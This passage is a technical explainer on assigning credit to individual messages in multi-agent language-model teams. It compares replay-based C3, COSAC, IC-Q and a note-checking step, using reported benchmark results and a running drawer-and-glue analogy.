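A developer who holds a complete record of a run can measure the effect of a message instead of relying on forecasts. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3:

1. Restore the pipeline to the moment before an agent wrote the message.
2. Have the same agent write several alternative messages from the same context.
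3. Let the later agents finish the run a few times from each alternative, and average the final scores.
4. Subtract from each average the mean of the other alternatives.

Suppose four alternative plans lead to average scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The credit for the first plan is

$$1.0 - \frac{0.5 + 0.5 + 0}{3} \approx +0.67.$$

The two middle plans get zero and the last gets −0.67. Training then makes the planner more likely to write plans like the first and less likely to write plans like the last. Each plan's comparison excludes the plan itself, because otherwise a good plan would raise the standard it is compared with.

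Credit of this kind is right on average, but a single estimate can be well off. If each plan gets $c$ runs, there are $n$ plans, and the score from any one plan varies with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the credit is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{c(n-1)}.$$

If four plans are run four times each, and each run is equally likely to pass or fail, the standard deviation of a plan's credit is about 0.29. A credit of +0.3 could easily be luck, while +0.67 is more likely to reflect a real difference.

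Deleting the planner's message and rerunning the pipeline measures how much better the team does with a plan than without one, but not whether this plan was better than another the planner could have written. It also gives the later agents an input they would never normally see. Chen and colleagues show that extra runs don't remove the resulting bias, although it is the same for every plan at that point and so doesn't change how the plans rank.

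### How well replay works

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, in a two-agent team. One agent wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and the other wrote the solution. To test the credits, Chen and colleagues ran each alternative plan another 16 times and compared the resulting ranking with C3's ranking after four runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69. The rankings from two separate sets of 16 runs had a correlation of 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained to predict the value of each plan reached only 0.29, though it needed no new runs to make its predictions.

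Teams trained with better credit assignment also answered more questions correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics questions, averaged over five training runs. Each method could score eight attempts per training question.

| Training method | Source of credit | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | A trained predictor | 69.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | The same score for every agent in a run | 74.5 | 93.4 |
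| C3 | Replay | 82.8 | 93.4 |

On MATH500, C3 beat the better of the other two methods by 8.28 points, but the gain disappeared on GSM8K, which is much easier. The agents had to keep each message short, so part of the MATH500 gain may come from learning to be brief. Chen and colleagues also trained one team with each method while allowing messages four times as long. In that test, C3 raised the average score on four sets of questions by 2.26 points over the untrained team, and MAPPO raised it by 1.17.

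In that longer test, C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO, even though it replays so much. Running a two-agent team eight separate times takes 16 messages. C3 instead has the planner write two plans and the solver write four solutions to each, which gives eight scored results from 10 messages.

The saving depends on having few agents. Eight scored runs spread over five or more agents leave fewer than two alternatives for each, so some agents have nothing to compare. Chen and colleagues also tested longer chains, always with 16 runs for each agent they examined. They split the runs in half and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking of the first agent's alternatives. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the ten-agent chain the first agent only read the question, and its wording made almost no difference to the result. This is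 hardly a fault of the method, but a developer who used those credits to train the first agent would be training it on noise.

Developers already run far larger teams. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reports that Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can direct up to 300 agents through 4,000 steps. Of the 84 methods, systems and other works in the survey, only C3 explicitly measures a single message's contribution by comparing that message with alternatives.

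Replay also measures a message's value given how the later agents currently behave. Even a perfect replay would therefore steer the sawmill away from extra-dry boards as long as the joiner rarely used the new glue. C3 removes the confusion caused by other agents changing at the same time, but it does not by itself find two methods that work only together.

### What a replay cannot restore

C3's guarantee holds only if the trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues' agents read only the question, earlier messages and fixed instructions, so restoring the text was enough to recreate the situation. The run can also include random events if the replay can redraw them with the same probabilities.

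Many useful agents change or consult outside systems, which may not be in the same state during a replay. An agent that has deleted a customer's account cannot delete it again in a replay unless the developer restores the database. An agent that consults a live website may find a different page. If such a difference affects the result and the replay neither restores the original state nor samples it afresh, the credit assigned to an agent can be wrong. Averaging over more runs will reduce the random variation in that estimate but won't correct the error.

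Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that without such a replay, a written record may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. The proof translates easily into drawers. Suppose a joiner feels each board, uses glue A on the dry ones and glue B on the damp ones, and writes down only which glue went into each drawer. Half the boards are dry, and every drawer holds. There are at least two possible explanations:

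| | Glue A holds on | Glue B holds on | Better glue for every board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | All boards | Damp boards only | A |
| Explanation 2 | Dry boards only | All boards | B |

Both explanations predict the same records, so no number of records is enough to choose between them. Testing each glue on matched boards would settle the question. So would both noting how each board felt and making a few drawers with the other glue.

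Zhang also warns that giving a model the same text again does not restore its exact internal state, because small differences in computation can change the words that follow. For most pipelines this probably just adds some noise, which developers can measure by replaying the same message several times before they compare different ones.

### Estimating credit without more tests

Replaying a run is quick when a computer can mark the answer instantly, but slow or expensive when each result needs a long set of software tests or a human judge. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate credit from the scores a team already has.

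COSAC sorts each agent's messages into groups of similar texts and fits a formula that predicts the final score from the groups. To judge a message, it has the later agents write several possible continuations, then uses the formula to estimate their scores. The later agents have to write more text, but COSAC needs no extra tests. For C3, Deshmukh and colleagues' formula for the number of extra tests gives 192 per round, with 12 runs per round, four agents and four continuations each.

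The formula can mislead if it only adds up a separate contribution from each agent. In the earlier example of 1,000 drawers, each firm used its new method one time in ten. Because each method usually did badly without the other, the best additive formula would give the combination of extra-dry boards and new glue a value of about 71 pence, when it really earns £8. Adding a term for the pair corrects this, since ten of the drawers combined the two. Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar improvement in a two-agent game where only the combination of choices mattered. However, the number of terms grows quickly when three or more choices have to fit together.

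They also trained a four-agent coding team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer. Each agent used its own copy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and only the finished program was scored. Averaged over training, programs passed 94.8 per cent of their tests with COSAC and 86.7 per cent when all the agents received the same credit, so the share of failed tests was 61 per cent lower with COSAC.

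This result is weaker than it sounds. Chance would produce a difference this large about 5 per cent of the time, and one of the ten programming tasks accounted for 81 per cent of the gain. Without that task, the shortfall fell by 24 per cent, with COSAC ahead on four tasks, behind on four and level on one or two. In 22 of the 30 comparisons, both teams ended with the same score. COSAC may help a team learn faster, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to produce better programs in the end.

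In Deshmukh and colleagues' comparisons, C3 did poorly. In a simple game with ten agents and a fixed number of scored attempts, its average shortfall was 0.27, compared with 0.13 for shared credit and 0.10 for COSAC. With two agents, shared credit did best. Chen and colleagues' two-agent team could reuse the same eight attempts to judge both agents, which helps explain why replay did so much better there. The choice between the methods seems to depend mainly on the number of agents and the resources needed to score an attempt.

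### Checking a note before using it

During training, a bad artifact can still spoil the work that follows. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Shared-State Collaboration in Resource-Constrained Visual Agents*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a simple check could keep errors from spreading. Small models answered questions about charts, slides and web images, either directly or after writing notes on a shared board. On a difficult set of chart questions, the main model got 13.9 per cent exactly right when it answered directly, but only 8.1 per cent when it wrote notes first. In many of the failures, the model had misread the chart, written the mistake down, and later treated its own note as evidence.

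Zhou then had the same model compare each note with the chart before adding it to the board, and discard any note that the chart didn't clearly support. Accuracy recovered to 13.1 per cent. This check ran between the steps of a single agent, and Zhou did not test it in the version with two agents, which scored 12.0 per cent without it. A similar check might well help at a handoff between agents, since the reader of a note faces the same risk whoever wrote it.

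In a sample of 100 notes, 92 per cent of the notes the check accepted were sound, but it accepted only 64 per cent of the sound notes. If 70 of 100 notes are sound, about 45 sound notes and 4 bad ones reach the board, compared with 30 bad ones without the check. Rejecting the other 25 sound notes did little harm here because the model could still look at the chart. A coder whose only plan is rejected has nothing to work from until the planner writes another.

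The check only brought the model back to about where it had been without notes, so answering directly was the best choice for these questions. The check would also not prevent a different failure that Zhou found in open-ended questions, where models that had written short notes then gave answers that were too short, because those notes could be true. All the models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may be less easily misled by their own notes.

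### Across company boundaries

The methods differ most in what they require a developer to see or control.

| Method | Access it requires | What a stage gets |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The inside of every component | The effect of a small change |
| TextGrad | Every message and every prompt | Advice in words |
| C3 | A complete trace, and the ability to rerun and score everything after any message | A measured comparison with alternatives |
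| COSAC | The messages, the final scores, and the later agents' models to write continuations | An estimated comparison with alternatives |
| IC-Q | Each agent's own view, plus three numbers after each handoff | A forecast of what will follow |
| Check before use | The artifact and the evidence behind it | A decision to accept or reject |

IC-Q is best suited to pipelines that cross company boundaries, because a firm can send a forecast without revealing its prompts, models or customer data. Such pipelines are beginning to appear. Moonshot released an early version of a feature that lets agents from different vendors work together. A2A messages could carry the three numbers if the firms agreed on what the numbers meant.

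But Li and colleagues assume that everybody reports honestly, and separate firms may not. Suppose two testing firms compete for a coder's work. One forecasts a score of 0.6 and delivers it, while the other forecasts 0.9 and delivers 0.5. Under IC-Q, the coder would keep sending work to the second firm, because it learns from the forecasts and never compares them with the final results. The customer could make that comparison without seeing inside either firm. If 100 jobs with an average forecast of 0.9 end with an average score of 0.5, the forecasts are too high, whether through dishonesty or honest error.

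A company could also replay its own messages through a partner's agent. It would need to see only the final scores, not how the agent works, but the partner would have to accept many trial jobs and make sure its agent remembered nothing between them. Removing sessions from MCP makes individual requests easier to repeat, except those that change a database or ship an order. For those, the partner would have to provide a test copy of its system that behaved like the real one.

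The most practical arrangement may be for each firm to use replay inside its own part of the pipeline and exchange forecasts with its partner at the boundary. Replay would reliably assign credit to messages whose effects show up in the firm's own part, and the partner's forecast would cover later effects. The forecast would still miss any property that the partner can't observe, such as the moisture in a board, so the firms would need to follow some artifacts to the final result. None of these studies tested this combination, or any method with agents that actually belonged to different companies.
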